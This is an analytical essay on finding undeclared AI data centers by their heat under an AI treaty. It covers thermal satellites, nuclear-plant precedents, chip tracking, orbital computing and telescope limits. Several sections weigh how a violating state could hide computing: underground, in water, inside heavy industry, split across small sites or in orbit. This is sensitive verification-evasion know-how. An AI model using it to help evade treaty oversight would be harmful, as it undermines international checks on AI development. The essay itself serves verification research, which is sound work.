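Nuclear plants are the best precedent because they also turn a lot of energy into heat, and states have tried to hide them. The clearest detection was of the uranium enrichment plant at Portsmouth, Ohio. It used gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers, and its compressors turned more than 90% of their electricity into heat. The plant drew about 2,260 megawatts at full capacity. Its three main buildings each covered at least 100,000 square metres, enough to fill several Landsat-5 pixels. All three roofs stand out clearly in a thermal image from March 1994, and an image from 1991 shows the plumes from the cooling towers.

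Portsmouth was an unusually easy target. It used about 6 kilowatts per square metre of building, six times the figure for Ajman. The gas inside also had to stay above roughly 70 °C to avoid condensing, which kept the halls and roofs hot, whereas data center halls are cool by design.

Landsat did worse with plants closer in size to an ordinary data center. Zhang examined a 1989 Landsat-5 image of China's Lanzhou diffusion plant, which he estimates gave off 77 megawatts of heat at its peak capacity, and found no clear heat signature on the roof. The plant may have been idle that day, or its roof may have been too narrow and too cool for the instrument to detect.

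A test at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York removed that ambiguity. The Carnegie Endowment obtained the operating record of a 60-megawatt research reactor with cooling towers, along with Landsat images from one day when it was running and one when it was shut down. The image taken while the reactor was running showed no convincing sign of heat.

Warm water was much easier to detect, because a pond spreads heat over a large surface and keeps it there, while a cooling tower sends it up in a narrow column of air. Before the accident at Chernobyl in 1986, the reactors there warmed more than 10 square kilometres of a shared cooling pond. Landsat-5 images taken afterwards showed that warm water had stopped flowing into the pond, so all four reactors were off. At the Mayak plutonium complex in the Urals, images from 1987 and 1993 show plumes up to 10 and 15 °C warmer than the rest of the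 lake. Zhang estimates that 1,000 megawatts requires a pond of two to eight square kilometres. At that ratio, a 100-megawatt data center would need up to 0.8 square kilometres, which is still dozens of Landsat pixels.

Gas centrifuges made uranium enrichment harder to detect by its heat. They use much less energy than diffusion, and a small centrifuge plant needs no special cooling system. Zhang calculated that detecting one from the temperature of its roof would take 20-metre pixels and a sensitivity of 0.1 K, beyond any commercial satellite of the time. HotSat-2's pixels are easily small enough, but sun and wind make the temperatures of ordinary roofs differ by more than 0.1 K. More efficient chips would likewise make computing harder to detect.

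Zhang relied mainly on visible-light images to look for undeclared plants. Declassified American spy photographs with a resolution of about 2 metres show six cooling towers at China's Jiuquan reactor, and earlier photographs show the last two under construction in 1965. Shadows reveal a tall stack and a security fence too thin to see directly. He expected thermal images to be most useful for checking whether a known plant was running. In his scheme, a suspicious image would lead to an inspection to determine what the plant was.

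### What satellites have shown of data centers

In December 2025, SatVu (2025) published a thermal image of a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, at 3.5-metre resolution. The image shows the cooling systems, substations and other equipment under heavy electrical load. The company described this activity as near-real-time, but the picture was about two years old, because its first satellite had stopped working in December 2023 and its second was not yet in orbit. The image shows that such a camera can distinguish the working parts of a site whose location is already known. SatVu also advertises that its images can reveal when a new data center starts up, days or weeks before its owner announces it, and whether only part of a campus is drawing power.

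Most of what outsiders know about data centers comes from visible-light images. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group with long experience analyzing images of nuclear sites, applied the same techniques to two data center sites, the first in Ajman. Khazna announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures there were complete, but an image from 3 April shows that workers hadn't finished the foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in late August. Khazna first said that the site would operate by the third quarter of 2025 and later gave December 2026 for the first phase, and the images supported the later date.

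The second site was xAI's original Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee. The local utility had published the capacities of two of its substations, 8 and 150 megawatts. A third substation in the satellite image was about the same size as the larger one, so the analyst estimated its capacity at 150 megawatts. The utility's later statements broadly agreed. By counting the cooling equipment, the analyst estimated 200 to 500 megawatts for the whole site, which is consistent with the published figure of 300.

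Outside observers also caught xAI exceeding a limit at Colossus. The company had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs from a chartered plane in spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing them, and a satellite image from October shows 12. The people who commissioned the flight already knew which site to photograph, and the turbines were large and stood in the open.

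Finding an unknown site is much harder, and the Federation of American Scientists doubts that visible images alone could do it. From above, a data hall looks like a warehouse because both are large flat-roofed boxes. The substations and chillers that could help distinguish it may be indoors, as they often are in hot countries. Commercial images also cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so imaging all of China once would cost more than $140 million even at the lowest price. The federation leaves thermal imaging for future work but expects walls, roofs, chillers and substations to show up at HotSat-2's resolution.

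Epoch AI runs the largest public search. By mid-2026 its map covered 99 sites, most of them in the United States and 15 in Texas alone, partly because many big sites are there and partly because permits and company statements are easy to find. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that the map covered an estimated 15% of the AI computing capacity delivered worldwide as of November 2025. Some construction records are not public, because state and local laws vary, and satellite pictures show only part of what happens on the ground. These gaps exist even though the companies on the map are not hiding. Smaller sites are even harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists concentrated on data centers of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings and lack the distinctive features of a big campus. Yet a 50-megawatt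 site could hold about 30,000 H100s, nearly two thousand times as many as the draft treaty would allow outside monitored facilities.

### Telling AI from other industry

Once a satellite has found a warm industrial building, an analyst has to work out what it does. The analyst can rule out steel furnaces, glassworks and gas flares by temperature, because they contain surfaces at hundreds of degrees, which shine strongly in the mid-wave band, while the cooling equipment of a data center is usually only some 10 to 20 K warmer than the air. A factory that works in shifts can be ruled out because it cools at night and at weekends, while a training cluster runs around the clock. But cold stores, chemical plants and other kinds of server hall also run around the clock, so timing doesn't distinguish them from a training cluster.

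The bitcoin mine at Rockdale is the hardest kind of facility to rule out because it is also a building full of chips, with large substations, rows of cooling equipment and a steady load. Ordinary data centers are nearly as hard. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites estimates that about 500 data centers worldwide exceeded 10 megawatts, and that AI accounted for less than a fifth of data center power use. AI's share has grown since then, but an inspector following up heat signatures would still visit many buildings that contain no AI chips.

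Some visible features help narrow the list of possible AI data centers. New AI halls use more power per square metre than older data centers, so they need more cooling equipment for their size. Photographs taken before the roof goes on can show the layout of the computer rows. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that software might one day search for such patterns automatically, but the software would need many labelled images, and telling data centers from other industrial sites would remain difficult.

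### How far should a treaty rely on infrared?

Researchers who design checks for AI agreements disagree about how well satellites can find hidden data centers. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) calls infrared imaging "particularly promising" for this, because AI chips give off so much heat and the heat is hard to mask. It lists remote sensing among the methods a state can use without the suspected state's permission. But it also says data centers could evade detection by being underground or by pumping their heat into a large body of water.

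They are right that a violator can't make the heat disappear, but the camera detects only the part that leaves exposed surfaces as infrared light, which is about one part in ten thousand in the Omaha example. They give no minimum size for a detectable site. The Brookhaven reactor suggests that it could be well above 60 megawatts with public satellites. A 3.5-metre camera should do much better, if someone has a reason to point it at the right place.

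Scher and Thiergart would track chips instead. They expect a violator to divide a large training run among many places, for example 100,000 H100s among twenty sites of 5,000 each. They estimate that each site would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as about 5,500 American homes, and consider that too small to stand out. They argue that a determined state would pay for this even if dividing the work raised its cost by 30%. States also own power supplies outside the civilian grid, such as naval reactors. Chips come from fewer than 20 factories, and each chip could be tracked from there under a treaty. They would still monitor data center construction as a second check.

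A key question is whether twenty scattered sites could train a model efficiently. Google has already trained its Gemini models across several data centers, but over its own very fast network. Harack, Trager and colleagues assume in *Verification for International AI Governance*, to be safe, that scattered training will work with little loss, so inspectors would have to cover small data centers as well as large ones. They would use satellite images to track the broad outlines of another state's investment in computing and power, and leave the detailed checks to equipment that both sides install inside data centers.

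Baker and colleagues also give satellites a minor role. They list satellite and aerial images, including infrared, among fifteen supplementary methods that they consider too limited or too easy to evade to stand alone. They think it would be hard to find a data center with such methods if it were underwater or otherwise well hidden by people who kept its secret. But they see an indirect benefit, because a state that fears satellites has to choose a more expensive and unusual site, which involves more people who might talk. For instance, few companies have built a data center underwater, so an intelligence service would know whose staff to approach.

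Chip tracking has its own weakness, as smuggling already shows. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China through 2025 in breach of American export controls, or about a third of the country's computing capacity. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. At H100 efficiency, 660,000 chips and their cooling would give off about a gigawatt of heat, as much as the largest data center campus in the world. Thermal images help little in finding them, because smuggled chips in an ordinary Chinese data center give off the same heat as legal ones. Export controls are weaker than the tracking that Scher and Thiergart propose, which would follow each chip from the factory to the end of its life. But any treaty would first have to locate the chips already in circulation.

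The AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A, is more optimistic. Its central recommendation is that the United States and China agree to move nearly all AI chips into data centers that both can inspect. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the scenario assumes that most chips are in giant data centers, which are hard to hide because each uses the output of entire power plants. Customer records from companies such as NVIDIA and TSMC would lead to most of the other chips. Together these methods would locate 98.5% of existing chips.

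The first assumption fits the evidence well. Epoch AI has mapped the giant American data center campuses using commercial satellite images and public documents, and a government would have better tools. The second is more doubtful, because a buyer who smuggles chips is trying to keep their final location out of the records.

Even a search that succeeded as planned would leave some chips that are hard to see. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had the equivalent of about two million H100s at the end of 2025. Of these, 1.5% would be 30,000, which would give off 45 to 51 megawatts of heat at one site or about 8 megawatts at each of six. The scenario takes place some years later, when both chip counts would be larger. It treats this risk as acceptable and estimates that a hidden project of that relative size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive lead.

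### Hiding a data center on Earth, and the traces it leaves

A data center buried out of view still has to shed its heat. Rock conducts heat so slowly that, with a 30-degree difference across 100 metres of granite, less than one watt gets through each square metre. Conducting 100 megawatts to the surface would therefore take more than 100 square kilometres of rock. An underground site has to send its heat out in air or water instead, and a thermal camera might record it at the outlets. Tunnelling also produces large amounts of broken rock over months or years, during which satellites pass overhead many times. An existing mine or bunker would avoid much of the digging but would still need a new power supply.

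Water hides heat by diluting it. A river carrying 100 cubic metres of water a second would warm by only a quarter of a degree if it absorbed 100 megawatts and mixed completely. But warm water tends to float, and it can form a plume like those at Mayak before it mixes. An installation in the sea would mix its heat into a far larger volume, but it would need power and data cables, installation ships and repair crews.

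A violator might instead put the computers inside heavy industry, where other heat would mask theirs. An aluminium smelter producing half a million tonnes a year draws about 800 megawatts. Ten thousand H100s beside it would add 15 to 17 megawatts, or about 2%, which is less than the normal variation in a big plant's output. Wasil and colleagues note that a data center inside a power station could also hide its electricity use from anyone watching the grid. A smelter that buys more power than its metal requires, or a power station that burns more fuel than its sales explain, is using the energy for something else. An analyst could find either discrepancy in the accounts without a satellite, but would need honest reporting or a good source of stolen data.

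Computers are hardest to find by their heat when they are split among many ordinary buildings. A site with 5,000 H100s gives off 7.5 to 8.5 megawatts of heat, with cooling included. If it used wet towers like those in Omaha, its fans would have a combined opening of about 13 square metres, roughly one HotSat pixel. An analyst would see one warm spot on a roof, similar to those on hospitals and shopping centers. At the 16-chip size that the draft treaty regulates, the heat falls to about 25 kilowatts. Even if all of it left as infrared light, it would warm a 100-metre Landsat pixel by only 0.4 K.

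However, dividing the hardware doesn't reduce the number of chips, and it requires more buildings, network links and people. Wasil and colleagues suggest watching customs records for surges in chip imports that the declared data centers can't explain, and asking banks to report unusual purchases of AI hardware. A violator might try to evade these checks with shell companies, older chips or domestic production, but each has drawbacks. For example, shell companies add people who know part of the secret, and older chips use more electricity for the same work, so they give off more heat.

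The power supply is often the most conspicuous sign of a single large site. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes how big campuses combine on-site gas turbines, a grid connection and backup diesel generators. A turbine that turns 40% of its fuel energy into electricity gives off 150 megawatts of heat for every 100 megawatts it supplies, and its exhaust leaves at several hundred degrees. The hot metal of the stacks is far brighter in the mid-wave band than any chiller. A project that generates its own power to keep its demand out of grid records therefore adds a much hotter target for thermal cameras, as well as a gas pipeline or regular fuel deliveries.

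## How far away in the solar system could a hidden data center be seen?

A data center in space is much easier to detect than one of the same power on Earth, because all its heat leaves as infrared light and the sky behind it is cold. The distance at which a telescope could detect it depends largely on whether the observer already knows where to look.

### The first data centers in orbit

On 25 November 2026 the U.S. Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the radio frequencies that satellites use, allowed SpaceX to launch up to one million satellites carrying AI computers. They will fly at altitudes of 500 to 1,002 kilometres, according to Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. The deadlines are one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035 and all of them by 2040, according to Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves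 Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, expects the first launches earlier, in the last quarter of 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceXAI will deploy standalone Nvidia Vera CPUs for Grok's agentic workloads*.

Others have similar plans. *To ODC or not to ODC* (Christensen and Shi, 2026) lists nine projects. Starcloud, an American startup, wants 88,000 satellites, and Blue Origin wants 51,600. Google and the imaging company Planet have a reference design with 81. Two Chinese projects would have 2,800 and 16. For comparison, about 15,000 working satellites of all kinds were in orbit in May 2026.

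Little of this has flown. Google and Planet plan their first test for early 2027, according to Via Satellite's *Are Orbital Data Centers the Next Frontier of AI Infrastructure?* (2026). Starcloud has launched one 60-kilogram satellite with a single H100. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) reports that the larger Chinese project, the Three-Body constellation, has 12 working satellites and has run Alibaba's Qwen3 model in orbit. *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), from NSDPI, a national security institute at the University of Virginia, describes the constellation as part of a broader Chinese military and intelligence strategy.

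Companies want to put data centers in orbit for the sunlight. In a dawn-dusk orbit, a satellite follows the line between day and night and rarely enters Earth's shadow. Forethought estimates that a solar panel there produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on the ground.

The best-documented design is SpaceX's first model, AI1. SpaceX's *Starmind* page lists a wingspan of 70 metres and a computing load that averages 120 kilowatts and peaks at 150. *Каждый спутник Star Mind от Маска получит панели мощностью свыше 250 кВт* (Jin, 2026) reports that Musk has since promised more than 250 kilowatts of solar panels on each satellite, about 20% more than the International Space Station has. According to NVIDIA (2026), the satellite will carry a version of the company's NVL72, a rack with 72 Rubin chips.

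Matching a one-gigawatt campus would take more than 8,000 of these satellites at 120 kilowatts each. But a single satellite could break the draft treaty. Based on NVIDIA's figures for Rubin sites on the ground, 72 chips can perform about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ 8-bit operations a second. At half that speed, they would reach the banned total of 10²⁴ FLOP in 18 days.

This weakens a common argument that nobody will train AI models in orbit because the links between satellites are too slow. Brandon Karpf, of the Japanese telecommunications company NTT, told Via Satellite that the best laser links between satellites carry about 100 gigabits a second, whereas NVIDIA connects a single chip to its cluster at about 7,200 gigabits a second. Forethought likewise expects early orbital data centers to mostly run models that are already trained. Slow links rule out a frontier training run spread over thousands of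 satellites, at least for now, but they don't affect a run that fits inside one satellite.

### How the radiators work

Liquid coolant picks up heat from the chips and carries it through pipes to a large flat panel, which radiates it away. Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, calculates the panel's area from the Stefan–Boltzmann law:

A = P/(εησT⁴)

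P is the heat, T the radiator's temperature and ε its emissivity. The factor η accounts for how much of the radiator's view the satellite or other objects block. With ε at 0.9, η at 0.85 and the radiator at 350 K, each square metre sheds 651 watts, so a megawatt needs about 1,500 square metres. The radiator also absorbs sunlight and Earth's infrared glow, and the satellite's other equipment adds heat. Turyshev's base case requires 2,500 square metres of radiator and 5,640 square metres of solar panels for each megawatt of computing.

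Raising a radiator's temperature from 350 to 385 K would cut its area by almost a third, but the coolant has to be cooler than the chips, which slow themselves down at around 83 to 85 °C. Forethought puts the practical ceiling for the coolant at 40 to 60 °C, or 313 to 333 K. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) adds that hotter chips leak more current and wear out sooner.

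Designers have chosen different compromises. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes a 16-megawatt satellite that spreads its chips across the back of the solar array, so the array also serves as a cool, one-sided radiator. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) would give each two-kilowatt computer its own panel of about 2 by 3 metres. AI1's radiator measures 110 square metres, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *SpaceX Just Unveiled Their First 'AI Satellite'* (2026).

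| Design | Heat shed per square metre of panel | Panel area per megawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal blackbody at 300 K, one side | 459 W | 2,200 m² |
| Combined solar and radiator panel at 20–30 °C, one side | 370 W | 2,700 m² |
| Small tethered computers | about 330 W | 3,000 m² |
| Turyshev's base case | 400 W | 2,500 m² |
| AI1, June 2026 design, average load | 1,090 W | 920 m² |

AI1's figure makes sense if the panel radiates from both faces. In that case, with an emissivity of 0.9, it would run at about 320 K under the average load and 340 K at peak. All these radiators shine brightest at wavelengths of roughly 8 to 10 micrometres. Searchers will know to use this band as long as silicon chips need temperatures like these and nobody adds special equipment to cool or shield the radiator.

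Some commentators doubt that cooling in orbit can work. Tokos (2026), in *Orbital data centers' feasibility gap is a governance risk*, cites a calculation that one orbital data center would need 200,000 square metres (2.15 million square feet) of radiators. By Turyshev's ratio, that area would be enough for about 80 megawatts. The radiators would be enormous for one spacecraft, but SpaceX plans to divide the load among hundreds of satellites.

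Mass is a more serious constraint. The Space Station's radiators, a 1990s design, shed about 13 watts per kilogram, so a megawatt would need 77 tonnes of them. Forethought thinks carbon-fibre panels could reach 175 watts per kilogram, cutting this to 6 tonnes, although nobody has flown such panels at this scale. Turyshev estimates that the whole satellite would weigh 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt of computing, while SpaceX advertises 70 kilowatts per ton, or about 14 kilograms per kilowatt. A 100-megawatt project would therefore weigh between 1,400 and 5,900 tonnes. Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, should carry about 150 tonnes per launch, so the project would take about 10 to 40 launches.

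### Easy to track, hard to identify

A project that needs dozens of large rockets is very unlikely to stay secret. American early-warning satellites watch for the infrared glow of rocket exhaust. Military radars track objects in low orbit down to about 10 centimetres across, and AI1 is 70 metres wide. Its heat is just as easy to detect. From 1,000 kilometres away, the 120 kilowatts it radiates at around 300 K has a brightness of about 30,000 janskys, tens of millions of times the detection limit of a good infrared survey. Forethought concludes that orbital data centers would be "unusually easy to observe and destroy".

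But a satellite's total heat reveals little about what it is doing. A solar-powered satellite gives off as much energy as it absorbs from the Sun, whether it is computing or not. When its chips are idle, the solar panels deliver less current. The energy they would have delivered stays in them as heat, so they warm up while the radiator cools.

An observer could detect that change by viewing the two parts separately. From 1,000 kilometres away, AI1 spans about 14 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). At a wavelength of 10 micrometres, a telescope with a one-metre mirror can separate details 2.5 arcseconds apart, or about 12 metres at that distance. Repeated images might therefore show when the computers were running and roughly how hard, but not what they were computing.

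Intercepting signals wouldn't help much either. An FCC notice on SpaceX's application says the satellites will rely mainly on laser links. Their narrow beams are much harder for outsiders to pick up than radio. A violator with a licensed constellation also wouldn't need to hide any satellites. If one in a thousand of SpaceX's million satellites worked on a secret project, the project would have 120 megawatts of computing in spacecraft that look like all the others.

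The constellation would also interfere with other infrared searches. If a million satellites were spread evenly around the Earth, between 35,000 and 70,000 would be above an observer's horizon at any moment, depending on their altitude, and each would be warm. The American Astronomical Society asked the FCC to take optical and infrared astronomy into account. According to Smith, the commission replied that effects on astronomy were outside its jurisdiction. Telescopes more than a million kilometres from Earth, such as the James Webb Space Telescope, avoid most of this problem.

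### A gigawatt at 40 AU

A machine far from Earth is hard to find because it is faint. For example, a data center 40 AU away could radiate one gigawatt evenly in all directions at 300 K, either from a black sphere 830 metres across or from a swarm of panels facing different ways.

At 40 AU, or 5.98 × 10¹² metres, the heat has spread over a sphere of 4.5 × 10²⁶ square metres. The flux at the telescope is

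F = 10⁹ W / (4.5 × 10²⁶ m²) = 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ W/m²

The next step is to find how much of this flux falls at a given frequency ν. Planck's law describes the spectrum of a blackbody:

B(ν) = (2hν³/c²) / (e^(hν/kT) − 1)

where h is Planck's constant and c the speed of light. B is the brightness in a single direction. Multiplying it by π gives the emission from each square metre of surface at that frequency, and dividing by σT⁴ turns this into a share of the total. The brightness at the telescope is therefore

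f(ν) = F × πB(ν)/(σT⁴)

At a wavelength of 12 micrometres, the frequency is 2.5 × 10¹³ hertz, hν/kT is 4.0, and πB is 1.35 × 10⁻¹¹ watts per square metre per hertz. Dividing πB by the total emission of 459 watts per square metre gives a share of 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁴ per hertz. The flux density f is then 6.5 × 10⁻³² watts per square metre per hertz, or 6.5 microjanskys. It peaks at 7.8 microjanskys near 17 micrometres.

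### What three telescopes could detect

NASA's Wide-field Infrared Survey Explorer (WISE) made the deepest mid-infrared survey of the whole sky in 2010. In their description of the mission that year, Edward Wright and colleagues put its sensitivity at 12 micrometres at about 1 millijansky (1,000 microjanskys) for a source five times as bright as the noise. The gigawatt machine is 150 times too faint to detect at that sensitivity. WISE ran out of coolant later in 2010 and continued only at 3.4 and 4.6 micrometres, where a machine would have to be about four times more powerful to be detected than at 12 micrometres.

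NEO Surveyor, which NASA is building to find asteroids that might hit Earth, will observe at wavelengths of up to 10 micrometres with a 50-centimetre telescope. Its sensitivity near 8 micrometres should be on the order of 100 microjanskys for one visit of a few minutes, judging by the size of its mirror and the glow of dust in the inner solar system. The gigawatt machine would deliver only 3 microjanskys at that wavelength.

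Webb is far more sensitive. Glasse and colleagues predicted in 2015 that its mid-infrared camera could detect a source of slightly less than 1 microjansky at 12.8 micrometres, with a signal ten times the noise, in 10,000 seconds (just under three hours). By the looser standard used for WISE, the limit for the same exposure is about half a microjansky. Webb would need only about a minute to detect the gigawatt machine if the telescope was pointing in the right direction.

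The table converts these sensitivities into the smallest detectable power for a 300 K machine against an empty sky. The distances to Mars and Jupiter are for when the planets appear at right angles to the Sun, because WISE looked in that direction and Webb often does too.

| Distance from the telescope | WISE, all-sky survey | NEO Surveyor, one visit (estimate) | Webb, 10,000-second stare |
|---|---|---|---|
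| Moon (0.0026 AU) | 0.6 kW | 0.1 kW | 0.3 W (in theory) |
| Mars (1.15 AU) | 130 MW | 30 MW | 60 kW |
| Jupiter (5.1 AU) | 2.5 GW | 0.6 GW | 1.2 MW |
| 40 AU | 150 GW | 34 GW | 70 MW |

WISE could have detected the waste heat from Earth's largest data center campus, 1.2 gigawatts, as far out as the asteroid belt, but at 40 AU it would have missed even a hundred such campuses in one place. With a long observation, Webb could detect a 90-megawatt data center at that distance, enough to complete a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP in a year on Rubin chips. Webb could detect the draft treaty's 16-chip cluster, which emits about 25 kilowatts, out to about 0.7 AU. WISE could have detected the same cluster out to 2.4 million kilometres, six times the distance to the Moon.

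These limits don't apply to a machine on the Moon's surface, because the ground there is also warm. At noon the lunar soil reaches about 390 K, hotter than the radiator. At night it falls to around 100 K and emits less than 6 watts per square metre. Diviner, the thermal instrument on NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter, has pixels of about 160 by 320 metres at its closest range. An extra 300 kilowatts would double the energy emitted by the ground in one such pixel at night. A lunar night lasts two weeks, so an uncovered site would have to shut down for half of every month to avoid being detected.

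### Why searching is so much harder than staring

Webb's limit is about 2,000 times lower than WISE's, and its larger mirror and longer exposure account for the whole difference. The mirror has 200 times the area, and the 10,000-second exposure is about 140 times as long as the total exposure WISE gave a typical spot. When the noise comes mainly from the glow of the sky, the faintest detectable brightness falls in proportion to the mirror's area and to the square root of the exposure time.

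Webb reaches this depth only over a tiny field of view. Its mid-infrared camera covers 2.3 square arcminutes, about a three-hundredth of the area of the full Moon. Each WISE picture covered almost a thousand times as much sky. Covering the whole sky once would take 67,000 WISE pictures or 64 million Webb pictures. At one minute per picture, long enough to detect the gigawatt machine at 40 AU, Webb would need 120 years, not counting the time to turn and settle. At 10,000 seconds per picture, it would need 20,000 years.

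A searcher could save time by focusing on the plane in which the planets orbit. The band within 5 degrees of that plane makes up 9% of the sky, and Webb could cover it in 11 years at a minute per picture. But a violator could put a data center outside the band by using more fuel, and no government would give the world's most powerful telescope to such a search for a decade.

A single picture can't distinguish a data center from the faint stars and galaxies around it, so astronomers have to take another and look for something that has moved. An object at 40 AU, seen 90 degrees from the Sun in the sky, drifts about 14 arcseconds a day. That is easy to notice between two pictures taken a day apart, but it also blurs long exposures. In 10,000 seconds the object moves 1.6 arcseconds, about four times the width of a point of light in Webb's images at this wavelength. If astronomers know the orbit,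 Webb can follow the target and avoid the blur. If they don't, they have to take many short exposures, then shift and add them for each possible motion. Each additional motion they try raises the chance of mistaking random noise for an object.

Motion is a bigger problem for close targets. Something at the Moon's distance moves about half an arcsecond every second, faster than Webb can track, so the 0.3 watts in the table is only theoretical. WISE reached its limit of 1 millijansky by adding together eight or more exposures of the same place, but a fast object appears in a different place in each one. In a single exposure, the smallest detectable power would be about three times higher.

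A larger survey telescope could close much of the gap. By the same scaling, a cold 3-metre telescope with WISE's field of view could find a gigawatt source at 40 AU anywhere in the sky in about four years. It would need some fifty times as many pixels as WISE to keep its images sharp. NEO Surveyor's mirror is only slightly larger than WISE's, and its targets are mainly asteroids near Earth.

### Telling a machine from an asteroid

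Natural objects in the solar system also glow in the infrared, because sunlight warms them. A dark, rotating body at a distance of d astronomical units settles at an average temperature of about

T = 278 K/√d

An object heated only by sunlight is at 278 K near Earth, 169 K in the middle of the asteroid belt, 122 K at Jupiter and 44 K at 40 AU. A computer with its own power supply needs a radiator near 300 K wherever it is, so it stands out more the farther it is from the Sun.

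At 40 AU, the machine would be far brighter in the mid-infrared than a natural body emitting the same total heat. Sunlight there delivers 0.85 watts per square metre, so a dark body 39 kilometres across absorbs and re-emits one gigawatt, as much as the machine. But at 44 K its glow peaks at 66 micrometres, far beyond Webb's range, and at 12 micrometres its heat is about six million times fainter than the machine's. Reflected sunlight adds around 0.004 microjanskys if the surface reflects a tenth of the light, which is still more than a thousand times fainter than the machine. A moving point of several microjanskys at that distance would have no obvious natural explanation. In visible light, the 830-metre machine would be fainter than the natural body, reflecting about two thousand times less sunlight.

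The energy source makes hiding there harder. A solar array at 40 AU with an efficiency of 30% would have to be 70 kilometres wide to supply a gigawatt, which is the size of a large asteroid. A nuclear reactor would be compact, but at the same efficiency it would add more than two gigawatts of waste heat to the gigawatt from the computers. The whole installation would then give off about three times as much heat as the machine in the calculation.

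In the asteroid belt, the searcher has many more natural objects to rule out. An asteroid one kilometre wide at 2.7 AU absorbs and re-emits about 150 megawatts, about as much heat as 100,000 H100s and their cooling give off, and the belt contains more than a million asteroids of at least that size. Temperature can still help distinguish a machine from an asteroid. A machine at 300 K is about equally bright at 12 and 22 micrometres, while an asteroid at that distance should be two to four times brighter at 22, depending on how much of its warmer day side faces the telescope. WISE observed at both wavelengths in 2010. This comparison works for a free-flying machine, but a data center on or inside a large asteroid would add little to the heat the asteroid already gives off.

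Near Earth's orbit, temperature no longer distinguishes a data center from an asteroid, because the day side of a dark asteroid can be hotter than a radiator. The data center's total heat also looks natural if it runs on sunlight. An observer would have to look for other differences, such as how the object moves. A spacecraft with large panels is very light for its size, so the pressure of sunlight pushes it off the path that a rock would follow. This effect led astronomers to suspect that 2020 SO, an object discovered in September 2020 and first listed as an asteroid, was artificial. They traced its orbit back to the launch of NASA's Surveyor 2 in 1966, and its spectrum matched the steel of the rocket's upper stage.

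### Proposals for a search, and how little anyone has covered

Loeb and Turner (2012), in *Detection Technique for Artificially Illuminated Objects in the Outer Solar System and Beyond*, suggested looking for artificial light. They calculated that existing telescopes could detect an object as bright as a major city at the edge of the solar system. To tell it from a natural body, they proposed measuring how its brightness changes with its distance D. A body that reflects sunlight fades as 1/D⁴ as it moves outward, because it receives less sunlight and less of the reflected light reaches Earth. A body that makes its own light fades as 1/D², because only the second effect applies. An object moving from 40 to 41 AU would dim by 9% in the first case and 5% in the second. A survey that measured thousands of distant objects over several years could pick out any that fade as 1/D².

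A data center doesn't need outdoor lights, but the same test works for heat. A natural body's total infrared brightness falls as 1/D⁴, and its mid-infrared brightness falls even faster because the body also gets colder. A nuclear-powered machine would fade as 1/D². A machine that ran on all the sunlight it could collect would fade like a natural body, so the test would miss it. *NASA and the Search for Technosignatures* (2018), a workshop report edited by Jason Wright and Dawn Gelino, describes a general advantage of searching for waste heat, which is that physics makes it inevitable, whereas sending a signal is a choice. The report also lists ambiguity as a drawback, because warm dust around a star looks much the same. Within the solar system, asteroids cause most of the confusion.

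In *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System*, Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu (2012) considered how confident we can be that the solar system contains no alien probes. That confidence depends on how much of each region observers have searched at a resolution fine enough to show a probe one to ten metres across. Observers had searched only a tiny part of the solar system that closely, so Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu concluded that such probes would probably have gone unnoticed. Few people had worked on the question. According to the NASA report, there were fewer than ten doctoral theses on searches for any kind of alien technology by 2018.

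Their pessimism applies less to a large data center. A small, inactive probe is cold and reflects little light, while a gigawatt machine at 300 K would have been bright enough for WISE to detect within about 3 AU of the telescope. However, the software that found moving objects in WISE's images was built to find asteroids, and a warm machine could have been catalogued as one. A first search could use existing WISE data to look for objects measured at both 12 and 22 micrometres that are too warm for their distance from the Sun. This would cover only machines that were running in 2010. A machine that a violator started later would first appear in data from NEO Surveyor.

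## What would a computer powered by a whole star look like?

No telescope could detect a gigawatt data center around another star, but a machine that used all the light of a star like the Sun would give off more than 10¹⁷ times as much heat. In his short 1960 article *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*, Freeman Dyson proposed looking for such heat. He was thinking of living space rather than computers, but the argument applies to any use of the energy.

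Dyson pointed out that an industry growing at 1% a year would expand a trillionfold in about 3,000 years, a very short time in the life of a star. By then it could be using the star's whole output. The building material could come from a planet like Jupiter. Taking Jupiter apart would require as much energy as the Sun emits in 800 years, and the pieces would make a shell two to three metres thick at twice Earth's distance from the Sun. The shell would be at 200 to 300 K and would shine brightest near 10 micrometres, a wavelength that telescopes on the ground can observe.

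The growth forecast is the weak part of the argument, since a society might stop growing long before it needed a whole star. The prediction about heat depends only on the conservation of energy. Dyson also expected some natural objects to look similar. In *Dyson Spheres*, the astronomer Jason Wright (2020) quotes Dyson's later advice against calling an object artificial unless it looks abnormal in at least two independent ways.

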